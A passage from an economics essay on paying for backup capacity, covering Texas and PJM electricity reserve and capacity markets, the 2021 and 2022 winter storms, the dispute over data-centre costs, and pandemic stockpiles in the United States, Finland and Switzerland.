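Texas adjusted the formula several times to encourage investment. According to King, changes in 2019 and 2020 raised the estimated probability of losing load, and a change in January 2022 raised the minimum reserves from 2,000 to 3,000 megawatts (MW). In 2022 the state also lowered the value of lost load from $9,000 to $5,000, which matches the market's price cap. That is only about a seventh of Brattle's estimate, so generators would still be underpaid in a severe shortage.

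ERCOT replaced the curve on 5 December 2025 (Thornton, 2025, *ERCOT Launches Real-Time Co-Optimization*). According to S&P Global, ERCOT previously bought operating reserves a day ahead and rarely moved the duty from one plant to another on the day itself. Its software now selects every few minutes which plants should generate and which should stay in reserve. Each type of reserve has its own demand curve, which sets what ERCOT will pay for each quantity. ERCOT derived these curves by splitting up the old one, as described in its *TAC Report* (2025). Scarcity still raises the energy price, though less directly. For example, a plant that can earn $490 for staying in reserve and has fuel costs of $100 will not generate for less than $590.

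### How PJM buys capacity

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. It also pays for operating reserves, but its prices have risen less in a shortage than those in Texas. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees PJM, describes in its *Order on Remand* (2026) the complaint that a limit of $850 per megawatt-hour on reserve prices was too low. A plant could offer energy at up to $2,000, so it might lose money by holding back some of its output to provide reserves. PJM relies mainly on an annual capacity auction to keep enough plants in business.

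PJM normally holds the auction about three years before the delivery year, which runs from June to May. It forecasts peak demand and adds enough reserve to limit expected shortages to one day in ten years. For 2028/29 this meant 20% more installed capacity than the forecast peak. PJM then sets a demand curve, which gives the price it will pay for each total amount of capacity. The price is high when capacity falls short of the target and declines as the surplus grows. PJM bases the curve on the revenue a new gas plant would need on top of its profits from selling energy. The emergency plant above would need $207 per megawatt per day to recover its missing $75,500.

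Owners offer their plants at the lowest price they will accept, and every winner receives the same price, set roughly where supply meets the demand curve. The curve's slope matters because, with a fixed target, the price would jump whenever a few plants opened or closed. A company with many plants could then close one and profit from the higher price paid to the rest.

PJM pays for each plant's expected contribution in the riskiest hours, not its full output. In the latest auction, PJM's benchmark gas plant was rated at 79%, so a 100 MW plant of that type could sell 79 MW of capacity. Solar farms get much lower ratings because the riskiest hours are mostly on dark winter mornings and evenings.

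PJM used to rate gas and coal plants by how often they broke down on average. This works if breakdowns are independent. Ten 100 MW plants that each fail 5% of the time then supply close to 950 MW in most hours. But if the failures come in the same cold week, the plants may supply half as much when customers need them most. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions Subject to Condition* (2024) approved a method that accounts for plants failing together from a common cause, and PJM first used it in the auction for 2025/26.

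A plant that delivers less than its share in a declared emergency pays a penalty of about $3,000 for each missing megawatt-hour. PJM derives this rate by dividing the yearly cost of a new plant, minus its profits from selling energy, by 30 hours of emergencies. The money goes to plants that delivered more than their share.

### Texas in February 2021

Freezing weather covered all of Texas in mid-February 2021. Heating demand rose sharply while power plants failed, and at 1:25 a.m. on 15 February ERCOT ordered utilities to start cutting power to customers. The grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 cycles per second for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, many of the remaining plants would have disconnected automatically, and restarting the grid could have taken weeks. The cuts lasted about 70 hours and reached 20,000 MW, and at least 4.5 million people lost power.

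The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from hypothermia, while a BuzzFeed News analysis of excess deaths put the toll at about 700. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic loss at $80 billion to $130 billion.

At the worst point, nearly half of ERCOT's generating capacity was out of service. In a joint inquiry into power plant failures across the south-central states, FERC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the industry's standards, attributed 44% of the failures to frozen equipment and 31% to fuel problems, mostly with natural gas. Gas wells and processing plants had frozen too, and Texan gas production fell by nearly half, so the cold was a common cause of failure in power plants and their fuel supply. Some gas companies had never registered their equipment as critical, so utilities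 cut off its electricity, which left power plants with even less fuel.

Plant owners had a strong financial reason to keep running. The value of lost load was then $9,000 per megawatt-hour, and the state regulator ordered ERCOT to hold the energy price at that level during the blackouts. A 100 MW plant that was offline for 70 hours missed $63 million of sales, and an owner who had sold the power in advance had to buy replacement power at that price. An owner who expected such a storm once in ten years should have been willing to spend up to about $6 million a year to keep such a plant running.

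Many power station owners in Texas had not winterized their plants before the 2021 freeze, even though FERC and NERC had recommended it after a similar freeze in 2011. The advice was voluntary, and no freeze as severe had occurred in the ten years between. Insulating a power station also helps little if the gas supply freezes, and limited liability protected owners from the largest losses.

ERCOT kept the high price in place for about 32 hours after the blackouts ended, which its market monitor initially estimated had added $16 billion to charges. Brazos Electric, a cooperative that supplied rural utilities, received a bill of about $2 billion and filed for bankruptcy. Customers of Griddy, a retailer that passed on wholesale prices, owed thousands of dollars for a few days of electricity. Most households had fixed rates, but the state let utilities and retailers borrow to cover their losses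 and recover the money from customers over up to 30 years.

### PJM in December 2022

For 2022/23, PJM had secured a reserve margin of 19.9%, above its target of 14.9%. A fast-moving Arctic storm reached the region on 23 December 2022, and demand ran well above PJM's forecast. By the next morning, about 47,000 MW of generation had failed, nearly a quarter of PJM's capacity. Gas plants made up about 70% of the failures.

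PJM called on demand response, asked the public to save electricity and avoided load shedding. Its neighbours Duke Energy and the Tennessee Valley Authority both had to cut off customers. PJM's extra capacity probably helped, although customers had paid for a lot of generating capacity that failed to run.

PJM charged the owners of failed plants about $1.8 billion, nearly half of that year's $3.9 billion auction total. Many owners disputed the charges, and a settlement reduced them by about a third. Lincoln Power, which owned two gas plants in Illinois, filed for bankruptcy and cited the penalties. The auction price was $50 per megawatt per day in most of the region, or $18,250 per megawatt for the year. A plant that failed throughout the roughly 23-hour emergency could owe more than it had earned for being ready. Penalties that large give owners a strong incentive to keep their plants ready,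 but only if the owners have enough money to pay them.

### The rise in PJM's capacity prices

Capacity in PJM was very cheap until the auction for 2025/26, as the figures in PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) show:

| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Auction total | Reserve margin secured | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2bn | 20.4% | 17.7% |
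| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7bn | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1bn | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4bn | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4bn | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The ninefold jump for 2025/26 happened because PJM expected more demand, old plants were closing, and the new rating method reduced how much capacity many remaining plants could sell. The totals before and after the jump are not fully comparable because a large utility area in Virginia rejoined the auction that year.

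The last three prices all hit a cap that PJM agreed with the region's governors. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026) explains that FERC has extended the cap, and a matching price floor, to the auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30. PJM estimated that without them the latest price would have been about $555 in most of the region. Customers would have paid $13.3 billion more for only 77 MW of additional capacity, because the auction had already selected almost every available plant.

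The estimate of these large savings for customers assumes that owners would have made the same offers without a cap. High prices are supposed to attract new plants, and PJM warns in its report that a cap can reduce investment. A cap that takes effect only when capacity is scarce recreates the revenue shortfall, or "missing money", that the auction was meant to fill. PJM also held this auction only 23 months before the delivery year, too late to start building most large plants.

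New and expanded plants contributed 525 MW, and PJM fell 6,831 MW short of its requirement. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* that Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy said the system was failing to bring in new plants or demand response and warned of "an intervention doom loop". PJM will still have a 14.7% reserve margin in 2028/29, so blackouts are not certain, but the risk will be higher than its standard allows.

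Data centres account for a large part of the rise. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated that they were responsible for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the latest auction's total and nearly half of the $63.6 billion charged over the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

Existing customers pay part of that money, because the auction sets one price for everybody. Suppose they need 1,000 MW and the price is $30 per megawatt per day, so they pay $30,000 a day. New data centres then add 50 MW of demand and push the price up to $300. The data centres pay $15,000 a day, while the existing customers' bill rises to $300,000 for the same capacity.

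Most of that increase is a transfer from customers to the owners of existing plants. The fall in the reserve margin is a real external loss, because it raises the chance of a blackout for everyone. That loss may also grow. PJM (2026) projected a possible shortfall of 50,000 to 60,000 MW within a decade, mainly because of large new users.

### The dispute over who should pay

In January 2026, the White House and the governors of PJM's states agreed that new data centres should pay for the capacity they need unless they supply their own or accept being cut off in a shortage. Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand* explains that this is difficult in practice because PJM bills the utilities and retailers that supply data centres, not the data centres themselves. State law determines how those companies divide the cost among their customers.

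PJM proposed an emergency purchase, which it called a reliability backstop, to fill the gap left by the July auction. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM would sign contracts of up to 15 years for new supply and pay an average of no more than $555 per megawatt per day. Buying the full 6,831 MW at that price would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years. PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) describes a design in which each area would pay according to its forecast growth in demand, with its share fixed for the whole period.

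Consumer advocates objected that households would pay for a problem they had not caused. In *PJM Reliability Backstop Procurement Comments*, the Joint Consumer Advocates also warned that PJM might buy too much capacity and leave existing customers to pay for unneeded plants. If a utility forecasts ten data centres and only four arrive, someone still has to pay for the capacity contracted for the other six.

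A second proposal would have required large new users that lacked matching new generation to cut their consumption when supplies ran short. PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) argued that serving such users should not make existing customers' supply less reliable. The requirement would have dealt directly with the external loss, since a grid operator can disconnect a data centre without disconnecting its neighbours.

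The data-centre industry replied that its own failures would hurt other people. Josh Levi, head of the Data Center Coalition, said its members' buildings handle medical records, emergency calls and card payments, according to New Project Media's *PJM to expedite emergency backstop procurement*. That is a good reason to protect those services, but a weaker one to exempt a building that mostly trains AI models, because training can often wait a few hours. Many data centres also have their own generators. In September, the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) order allowed PJM to call on backup generators as a last resort in an emergency.

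FERC let neither plan go ahead as written. On 29 September it suspended the emergency purchase for five months and ordered a hearing on who should pay, though it encouraged PJM to file a better version instead (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Practice*). PJM had to postpone taking offers, which it had planned to start the next day, and FERC's chair, Laura Swett, called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). On 9 October FERC rejected most of the plan for limiting large users' consumption, saying it intruded on the states' powers and appeared to discriminate between customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The Department of Energy sided with households on who should pay, urging PJM to charge large new users for the plants and power lines that serve them (*Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect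 Ratepayers*, 2026).

By early November, the emergency purchase had shrunk sharply. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that utilities had lowered their forecasts of demand from large users, and that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated PJM might need as little as 630 MW. The consumer advocates' fear of buying too much looks well founded, because PJM had been about to sign 15-year contracts based on forecasts that changed within months. The lower forecasts may also be a sign that utilities forecast more carefully when their own customers could have to pay for a mistake.

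### The case against capacity markets

Critics argue that capacity markets make customers pay for more reliability than they want. At $325 a day, a megawatt of capacity costs about $119,000 a year. PJM's standard allows one day of shortage in ten years. If that shortage lasts five hours, the last megawatt PJM buys is needed for half an hour a year on average, so customers pay about $237,000 for each megawatt-hour of outage it prevents. That is nearly seven times Brattle's estimate of what a lost megawatt-hour is worth in Texas.

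The result depends heavily on how long shortages last. A three-day blackout once in 30 years would also meet the standard. If it lasted 70 hours, as the Texas blackout did, the cost would be about $51,000 per megawatt-hour saved. People would probably also pay more to avoid three days without heat than to avoid one short interruption. PJM may still be aiming too high, but by much less than the first calculation suggests.

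Capacity markets also depend on the operator's model, and a small error in it can be very expensive. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt PJM's model in *Full of Cold Air* and estimated that its errors had cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells an energy model and follows the data-centre industry closely, so it has an interest in the dispute. The argument is still plausible in principle, because when capacity is tight, a forecast that is a few thousand megawatts too high can raise the price paid to every plant in the region.

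Frequent rule changes make matters worse. In a statement on the price cap, a FERC commissioner said PJM had been in a "constant state of triage" since an earlier dispute delayed its auctions. A developer who needs 20 years of revenue to pay for a plant can't rely much on a one-year price that regulators may cap at the next auction.

Defenders of competition reply that these are faults of PJM's design. *The capacity market crisis is a design problem* (Greene and Willey, 2026) argues that prices spike because PJM relies too much on short-term prices. If utilities had bought most of their capacity under long contracts, a jump in the auction price would have affected only the remainder, and developers would have had steadier income. PJM moved in this direction in June 2026, when it began matching large users with suppliers for contracts that often last ten years or more (PJM, 2026). Such contracts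 also make data centre owners pay for their own reserves, so PJM does not have to work out each customer's share.

Abandoning capacity payments would not solve the harder problem of plants that fail when called on. Texas had no capacity market in 2021, and its plants froze despite a price of $9,000. Texas has since required power stations and important gas facilities to prepare for winter, and it enforces this with inspections and fines. ERCOT met record winter demand without load shedding in the storm of December 2022, but that storm was shorter and milder in Texas than the one in 2021, so it did not fully test the new rules. Still, inspectors can find problems such as an uninsulated pipe before a plant fails, when even a large penalty for failure would come too late.

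## Pandemic stockpiles in the United States and Finland

Unlike a power station held in reserve, which can earn some money in ordinary years, a stockpile of masks or vaccines earns nothing until an epidemic comes, and much of its value then goes to people who never paid for it. A hospital's spare masks protect its nurses, but they also slow the spread of disease among people who will never be its patients. Hospitals therefore have too little reason to prepare for a pandemic on their own, and many governments pay for part of the backup.

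### Why medical stocks are hard to maintain

Medical goods expire, so a stockpile has to be continually replaced. Suppose a government wants to hold 500 million respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles. At 60 cents each, they cost $300 million. If they last five years, replacing a fifth of them every year costs $60 million. An official who skips a year saves that $60 million, and nobody notices unless an epidemic starts. After five skipped years, the warehouse is still full, but every mask in it has expired.

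Managers can avoid this waste through rotation, which means selling their oldest goods to hospitals while the goods are still usable and buying new ones. But they can only rotate as much as hospitals use within the product's shelf life. If hospitals use 50 million respirators a year and each lasts five years, at most 250 million can rotate. American health officials estimated in 2020 that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion. Smallpox vaccine has hardly any ordinary customers, so almost none of it can rotate.

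A pandemic also causes shortages everywhere at once. Hospitals all need masks in the same weeks, so they can't borrow from one another, and in 2020 dozens of governments restricted exports of medical goods.

### The masks that officials did not replace

The United States has kept a Strategic National Stockpile of medicines and supplies since 1999. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, officials released about three-quarters of its N95 respirators and a quarter of its simpler face masks, and never fully replaced them. Congress cut the stockpile's budget from almost $600 million in 2010 to less than $480 million in 2013, and officials spent most of what remained on other threats. The Congressional Research Service (2023) found that, excluding Covid-19 money, three-quarters of the spending on medical supplies between 2015 and 2021 went to preparing for smallpox and anthrax.

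The officials made this choice because no company would keep making an anthrax treatment without a government buyer, whereas masks were on sale everywhere. But a supply that is plentiful in normal times can run out in a pandemic. In February 2020 the health secretary, Alex Azar, told Congress that the stockpile held about 12 million usable N95 respirators and 5 million expired ones. The usable ones were about a third of 1% of the estimated need.

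In April 2020 an association of hospital buyers reported that the price of a typical N95 had risen from 38 cents to $5.75. At that price, the 500 million respirators in the example would have cost about $2.6 billion more than at 60 cents each. A buyer who expected such a shortage once in 40 years would roughly break even by spending $60 million a year on replacements, not counting storage costs or infections prevented. But much of the extra $2.6 billion would be a transfer to sellers, and releasing a large stock would have held prices down. The stronger argument for the stock is that it would have spared nurses from reusing masks for days.

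### The low-cost ventilator

American officials tried to prepare for a shortage of ventilators, the machines that help patients breathe. In 2010 the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a federal agency that funds emergency medicine, hired a small Californian firm, Newport Medical Instruments, to design a cheap, easy-to-use model. The contract was worth $6.7 million over three years, according to Infection Control Today's *BARDA Funds Development of Next-Generation Portable Ventilators*. The New York Times later reported that the government hoped to buy about 40,000 machines for less than $3,000 each, when hospital ventilators often cost more than $10,000.

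Newport had built working prototypes by 2011. Covidien, a much larger company that already sold ventilators, bought Newport in 2012. Covidien asked for more development money and a higher price, and in 2014 it told officials that it wanted to leave the contract because the work was not profitable enough. Some officials and rival executives suspected that Covidien had bought Newport to keep a cheap machine off the market. MassDevice reported a different account from Medtronic, which acquired Covidien in 2015. Medtronic said the prototype had failed to win approval for use in newborns, which the contract required.

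Nobody has settled which account is right, but the contract gave Covidien, Newport's new owner, little reason to continue. BARDA had paid for a design, and the profit was to come from later sales at a deliberately low price. Those sales could have transformed Newport, but they were small for Covidien, and each one might have replaced the sale of a more expensive machine.

BARDA started again with Philips in 2014. Regulators approved the new ventilator in July 2019, and the government ordered 10,000 at $3,280 each, but Philips had delivered none when the pandemic began. Maintenance had also lapsed on the government's existing ventilators, and a dispute over the repair contract left more than 2,000 of them out of service in early 2020.

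The government then hurriedly ordered ventilators from several companies. The table's figures come from Bloomberg's *U.S. Prematurely Cancels Ventilator Contracts with Three Makers*, except for the size of the Philips order, which comes from DOTmed.

| Maker | Ventilators ordered | Contract value | Price each | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | about 43,000 | $646.7m | $15,000 | 12,300 |
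| Hamilton | 25,574 | $552.0m | $21,600 | at most 4,518 |
| Vyaire | 22,000 | $407.9m | $18,500 | at most 4,000 |

Congressional investigators accused Philips of charging almost five times the earlier contract price. Philips told ProPublica that the machine's list price was $21,000 and that $15,000 reflected the cost of fast delivery (*The Trump Administration Is Backing Out of a $647 Million Ventilator Deal*). The new order was for a more advanced model, so the two prices are not fully comparable.

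Most of these machines turned out not to be needed. Doctors learned to treat many patients with less invasive forms of oxygen, and the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration cancels ventilator orders, saying stockpile is full* (2020) reported that officials were cancelling orders by September 2020 because the stockpile was full. A cheap fleet bought in advance would therefore have saved fewer lives than planners expected. It would still have saved money, because 40,000 machines at $3,280 each would have cost $131 million, and the government could have learned more before ordering 90,000 others.

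### The factories that lost their customers

High prices in 2020 drew dozens of American firms into making masks. Prestige Ameritech, a Texas mask manufacturer, had bought a factory and hired about 150 people during the 2009 pandemic. When imports became available again, it lost its new customers and had to lay off the workers. In January 2020 its co-owner, Mike Bowen, offered to restart four idle N95 lines that could make 1.7 million respirators a week, but federal officials did not accept the offer.

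The companies that started making masks in 2020 had much the same experience as Prestige Ameritech after 2009. By mid-2021, imported surgical masks sold for as little as a cent or two, while American ones cost about 10 cents. DemeTech, a Florida maker of surgical thread that had spent tens of millions of dollars on mask production, had about 30 million respirators it could not sell in February 2021, when many nurses were still reusing theirs. Hospitals had contracts with their usual distributors and hesitated to switch to an unfamiliar brand. Several of the new manufacturers stopped production within months.

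Gloves were even harder, because making them requires a chemical industry as well as a factory. In 2021 the federal government awarded $123 million to Blue Star NBR for a plant in Virginia to make the rubber used in medical gloves. Two years later the plant had not begun production.

These firms were in the same position as the suppliers modelled by Capponi and colleagues. In an emergency, hospitals benefited from having American factories, but the rest of the time they bought the cheapest masks. Congress tried to correct this in November 2021 by requiring three federal departments to buy American protective equipment on contracts of at least two years. Since 2023, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, has also paid its share of the extra cost when a hospital buys American-made surgical N95s. In effect, both measures pay manufacturers for readiness through the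 price of each mask.

The government has also raised tariffs on Chinese masks and gloves. Tariffs cost the treasury nothing, but they make hospitals pay more every year without guaranteeing an American factory, because a hospital that stops buying Chinese gloves is likely to buy Malaysian ones.

### The American stockpile in 2025 and 2026

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the health department, runs the stockpile. ASPR's *FY2026 Operating Plan* (2026) shows that Congress provided $980 million for the stockpile in fiscal year 2025 and $1 billion in 2026. The president asked for $938 million for 2027, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*.

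These sums are less than half of what the government's own experts think the stockpile needs. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), published in July 2026, estimates those needs at $2.1 billion for each of 2027 and 2028, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. This estimate does not replace the president's request. Officials who run a programme have some reason to estimate its needs generously, but auditors have found real gaps.

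The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the U.S. stockpile held most of the recommended types of product but often too little of them. Health officials blamed their budget. According to HSToday, they also did not review the stock annually for fiscal years 2020 to 2022, although they spent $6.1 billion of Covid-19 relief money on new supplies. Without a review, Congress can't easily tell which shortages the budget has caused.

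Distributing stockpiled goods is a separate difficulty. A later GAO audit found that the health department had still not fixed the problems states had when requesting supplies during the Covid-19 and mpox emergencies (Government Executive, *Is the strategic national stockpile ready for the next emergency?*, 2024).

Part of the responsibility has since moved to the states. Following a presidential order of March 2025, ASPR's *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program* helps them stock their own masks and other commercially available goods. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that the federal stockpile gives priority to specialised products that are hard to buy commercially. Federal officials therefore again expect others to stock masks. Local stocks can reach hospitals faster, but a state that stocks masks also slows an epidemic in neighbouring states, so each state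 has a reason to buy too few.

### How Finland pays for its stocks

Finland has prepared for trade disruptions since the Cold War. Its National Emergency Supply Agency manages many kinds of stocks, including medical supplies. The exact contents are secret, but Wikipedia's *National Emergency Supply Agency* lists about five months' consumption of fossil fuels and six months' of grain.

The money comes from the strategic stockpile fee, a charge on energy that goes into a fund outside the state budget. The fee is a levy, meaning a charge on a sector's users or firms that the law reserves for one purpose. A similar levy could pay for non-AI fallbacks. The fee fell mainly on fuels until a law that took effect on 1 April 2026 shifted it mainly to electricity, raising the electricity rate from 0.013 to 0.085 cents per kilowatt-hour. According to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Funding* page,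 the fee will raise about €66 million in 2026 and €92 million in 2027.

The fee is small for most households. Including value-added tax, a household with electric heating that uses 20,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays about €21, of which €18 is the recent increase. A household in a small flat that uses a tenth as much pays about €2. Someone who buys 1,000 litres of petrol a year pays about €7 more. Households also pay some of the fee through the prices that shops and factories charge.

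The full cost is higher than the fee. The fund is worth about €2 billion, mostly in stored goods. If the state could instead use the money to repay debt at 3% interest, holding the goods costs about €60 million more a year. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025* puts the cost of stockpiling at €4.53 per resident, but this figure excludes the cost of capital.

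Medicines are different because private companies and hospitals hold most of the stock. Since 1984 Finnish law has required manufacturers, importers and hospitals to keep two weeks' to ten months' worth of certain medicines, depending on the type. The 2026 *List of products to be stocked as obligatory storage* from Fimea, the medicines regulator, has 1,350 products. Companies usually keep the required amount in a wholesaler's ordinary warehouse, where older packs go out to pharmacies and new ones replace them, so few expire.

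Finland pays companies for the capital they tie up in compulsory medicine stocks. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Applying for compensation for the compulsory stockpiling of medications for 2025* (2025) gives the rate as an official reference interest rate plus two percentage points. If the reference rate is 2.5%, a company with €1 million of medicines in its compulsory stock receives €45,000 a year.

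The arrangement seems to work for everyday shortages. *Can a national storage obligation for medicines prevent shortages?* (Ravela, Aaltonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland had 13 shortages in 2022 for every 100 products with a storage obligation and 24 for every 100 without one. Among shortages lasting at least three weeks, medicines on the Finnish list accounted for 8% in Finland but 19% in both Sweden, which had no such obligation, and Norway, which had a more limited one.

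The comparison with Sweden and Norway makes it less likely that Finland just chose medicines that rarely run short. It does not prove that storage explains the whole difference, since the countries also differ in their suppliers and prices. A year of ordinary shortages also does not show how the system would perform in a pandemic. If demand rose tenfold, stock equal to ten months of normal sales would last one month.

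### Finland's masks in 2020

Finland's reputation for preparedness suffered in the spring of 2020. When the agency opened its stores of protective equipment, the respirators were past their expiry dates. The labour minister told a member of parliament that the agency had bought them for the 2009 pandemic and had neither renewed nor destroyed them (Finnish Parliament, *Svar på skriftligt spörsmål om föråldrade produkter i försörjningsberedskapslagret*, 2020). A state laboratory tested the respirators in February 2020 and found that they still met a standard recommended by the World Health Organization.

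The minister added that the agency rotated its other stocks continuously. The agency had a large fund, but the minister said it had no direct legal duty to hold protective equipment against the virus. Under the national pandemic plan, that was mainly the job of health-care providers. According to a commentary by MTV Uutiset, the hospital districts did not have the quantities that official guidance called for.

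The agency, which had always bought slowly and checked its suppliers carefully, then had to buy masks in a market where sellers could demand payment in advance. Two orders from China, which together cost about €10 million, failed (ScandAsia, *Two Finns suspected in scandal regarding imported face masks from China*). In one, the agency paid €4.9 million to a former payday lender and his business partner for masks that proved unsuitable for hospitals. The head of the agency resigned in April 2020 (Kauranen, Reuters). Prosecutors later dropped fraud charges against the two men, though the agency continued to demand its money back (Møller, *Finnish prosecutor drops charges against payday lender over failed Chinese mask deal*).

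The National Audit Office of Finland judged that the country had mostly kept essential supplies moving during the pandemic and that the main failure was in protective equipment. It also found that the fund had been valuable because it let the agency spend immediately to keep cargo ships running. Finland imports much of what it needs by sea, and planners had not stockpiled shipping services.

### Compulsory stocks in Switzerland

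Switzerland relies even more on private firms. Companies that import or first sell fuel, grain, fertiliser, certain medicines and other essentials must hold a minimum stock, usually enough for three to four and a half months. They own the goods and rotate them through their normal business, and a federal guarantee lets them finance the stock with cheap loans. Industry associations compensate the firms from a charge on each sale or import, which the firms pass on to buyers. The government has estimated the cost at about 12 francs per resident a year. The system protects only listed goods. Switzerland gave up its ethanol reserve when it privatised the state alcohol business in 2018, and in 2020 it ran short of the alcohol needed for hand disinfectant. Items can also be difficult to remove from the list. In 2019 the government proposed dropping coffee because it has almost no calories, but shelved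 the plan after importers and others objected.

### Yearly budgets and reserved levies

The main argument for a levy is that politicians don't have to vote to fund the backup each year. American legislators cut the stockpile's budget soon after the 2009 pandemic, when the deficit was large. Finland kept collecting its levy during those years.

But a levy can shrink without a vote. Finland charged a fixed number of cents per litre or kilowatt-hour, so inflation and falling fuel use reduced the levy's real revenue. The Finnish Government acknowledged in *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laeiksi nestemäisten polttoaineiden valmisteverosta annetun lain liitteen* (2025), the bill that raised the fee, that this revenue had fallen by more than a quarter in real terms over ten years. The agency ran persistent deficits and gave up measures it considered important, and politicians could ignore this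 for years because nobody had to vote for a cut.

The same bill explains why the finance ministry opposes reserving tax revenue for specific purposes. The ministry argues that a reserved levy bypasses parliament's yearly choice between priorities, and that its yield depends on energy use, which has little to do with how many masks or how much grain the country needs. Ordinary budget money could rise or fall with the need. Ministers kept the levy anyway. Of 21 responses from business, 17 opposed putting the increase on electricity. Several respondents wanted everyone who benefits from the stocks to contribute.

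The finance ministry is right that a parliament could do better than a fixed charge by adjusting funding to need, but the American record suggests that legislators often do not do this. Finland's new arrangement combines both methods. The levy pays for stocks and projects, while the state budget pays the agency's running costs of about €25 million a year and can top up the fund. In a crisis, the fund may also borrow up to €600 million with the government's permission, whereas the United States had to wait for Congress to pass emergency spending laws in March 2020.

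Finland had reserved funding for its stockpile, but its masks still went out of date. Preventing this would have required someone with a clear duty to replace them and an auditor who checked the expiry dates.

### Stored goods and warm capacity

The Finnish minister said emergency stocks exist to buy time until other supplies arrive. How much stock a country needs therefore depends on how fast its factories can respond. Warm capacity is a production line or team kept partly in use so that it can expand quickly. Unlike an idle line, it has running machines and trained workers.

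Suppose a country would need 10 million respirators a week in an epidemic, and that imports stop. It can stockpile respirators bought at 60 cents each and replace a fifth of them every year. Each week of supply costs $1.2 million a year. Or it can support a factory that normally runs at one-fifth of its capacity, making 2 million a week, and can reach 10 million within three weeks. If the factory's respirators cost 20 cents more each than imports, the extra cost is about $21 million a year. The country also needs three weeks of stock to cover the delay, which brings the total to about $24 million a year.

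With these invented figures, storage is cheaper than warm capacity if the shortage lasts less than about 20 weeks, and more expensive if it lasts longer. A stock that covered a year would cost $62 million a year. Most countries would want some of each.

After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the American company 3M installed extra respirator machinery at several plants and left it mostly unused. In early 2020 this spare capacity helped 3M double its global output to about 100 million respirators a month within roughly two months. Demand still far exceeded supply, partly because the machines needed a fine plastic fibre for the filters that was scarce everywhere.

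Paying for capacity does not guarantee that it works. In 2012 the American government agreed to help Emergent BioSolutions prepare a plant in Baltimore to make vaccines in a pandemic, and in 2020 it made the company the only domestic manufacturer of two Covid-19 vaccines. Workers contaminated a batch, ruining millions of doses, and Emergent had to stop production for months. The government cancelled the contract in 2021, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *BARDA cuts ties with COVID-19 vaccine manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions* (2021). Regularly making an ordinary vaccine at the plant could have exposed its problems earlier.

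Newer American contracts do more to address such risks. ASPR (2026) describes federal manufacturing agreements with terms on how production would continue if a plant closed or a supplier failed. It also warns that a single flood may knock out both a production line and its backup if they are at the same site.

### What spare vaccine capacity is worth

Vaccine capacity is worth far more to the public than to the companies that build it. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) estimated the value of vaccinating more people sooner, based on the deaths, lost output and lost schooling this would prevent. Even with the capacity already planned, each extra course of yearly capacity, enough to vaccinate one more person a year, was worth between $576 and $989 to the world in 2021. Manufacturers were charging between $6 and $40 per course. A company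 that built more capacity would have collected at most 7% of its value, so even a very profitable vaccine maker had reason to build too little.

The same reasoning favours paying before a pandemic. In 2023 the European Commission agreed to pay up to €160 million a year to reserve factory capacity for 325 million doses, or about €1 a year for each two-dose course. If an extra course is worth €500 in a pandemic, the payment is worthwhile when the chance of needing it is above 0.2% a year. This assumes that the factories can make the right vaccine and would not have been available otherwise. If they would have existed anyway, the Commission has mostly bought priority access, as Toyota did with some of its chip suppliers.

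*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2022) considers a much larger programme, costing $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards, that would let manufacturers produce enough vaccine for 70% of the world's people within six months. It estimates an expected net benefit of hundreds of billions of dollars, and finds that a smaller version would be worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone. These results depend on scientists finding a vaccine quickly and on how often severe pandemics occur, which nobody can estimate precisely from a few centuries of records. But the estimated benefits exceed the costs by so much that they could be several times too high without changing the conclusion.

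### Preparing for the last crisis

Critics say that governments stockpile for the crisis they remember, and there is plenty of evidence for this. The United States spent heavily on anthrax defenses for its stockpile after the letter attacks of 2001, but the stockpile had few masks in 2020. Officials then ordered about 90,000 ventilators from three companies and cancelled most of the ventilators within months.

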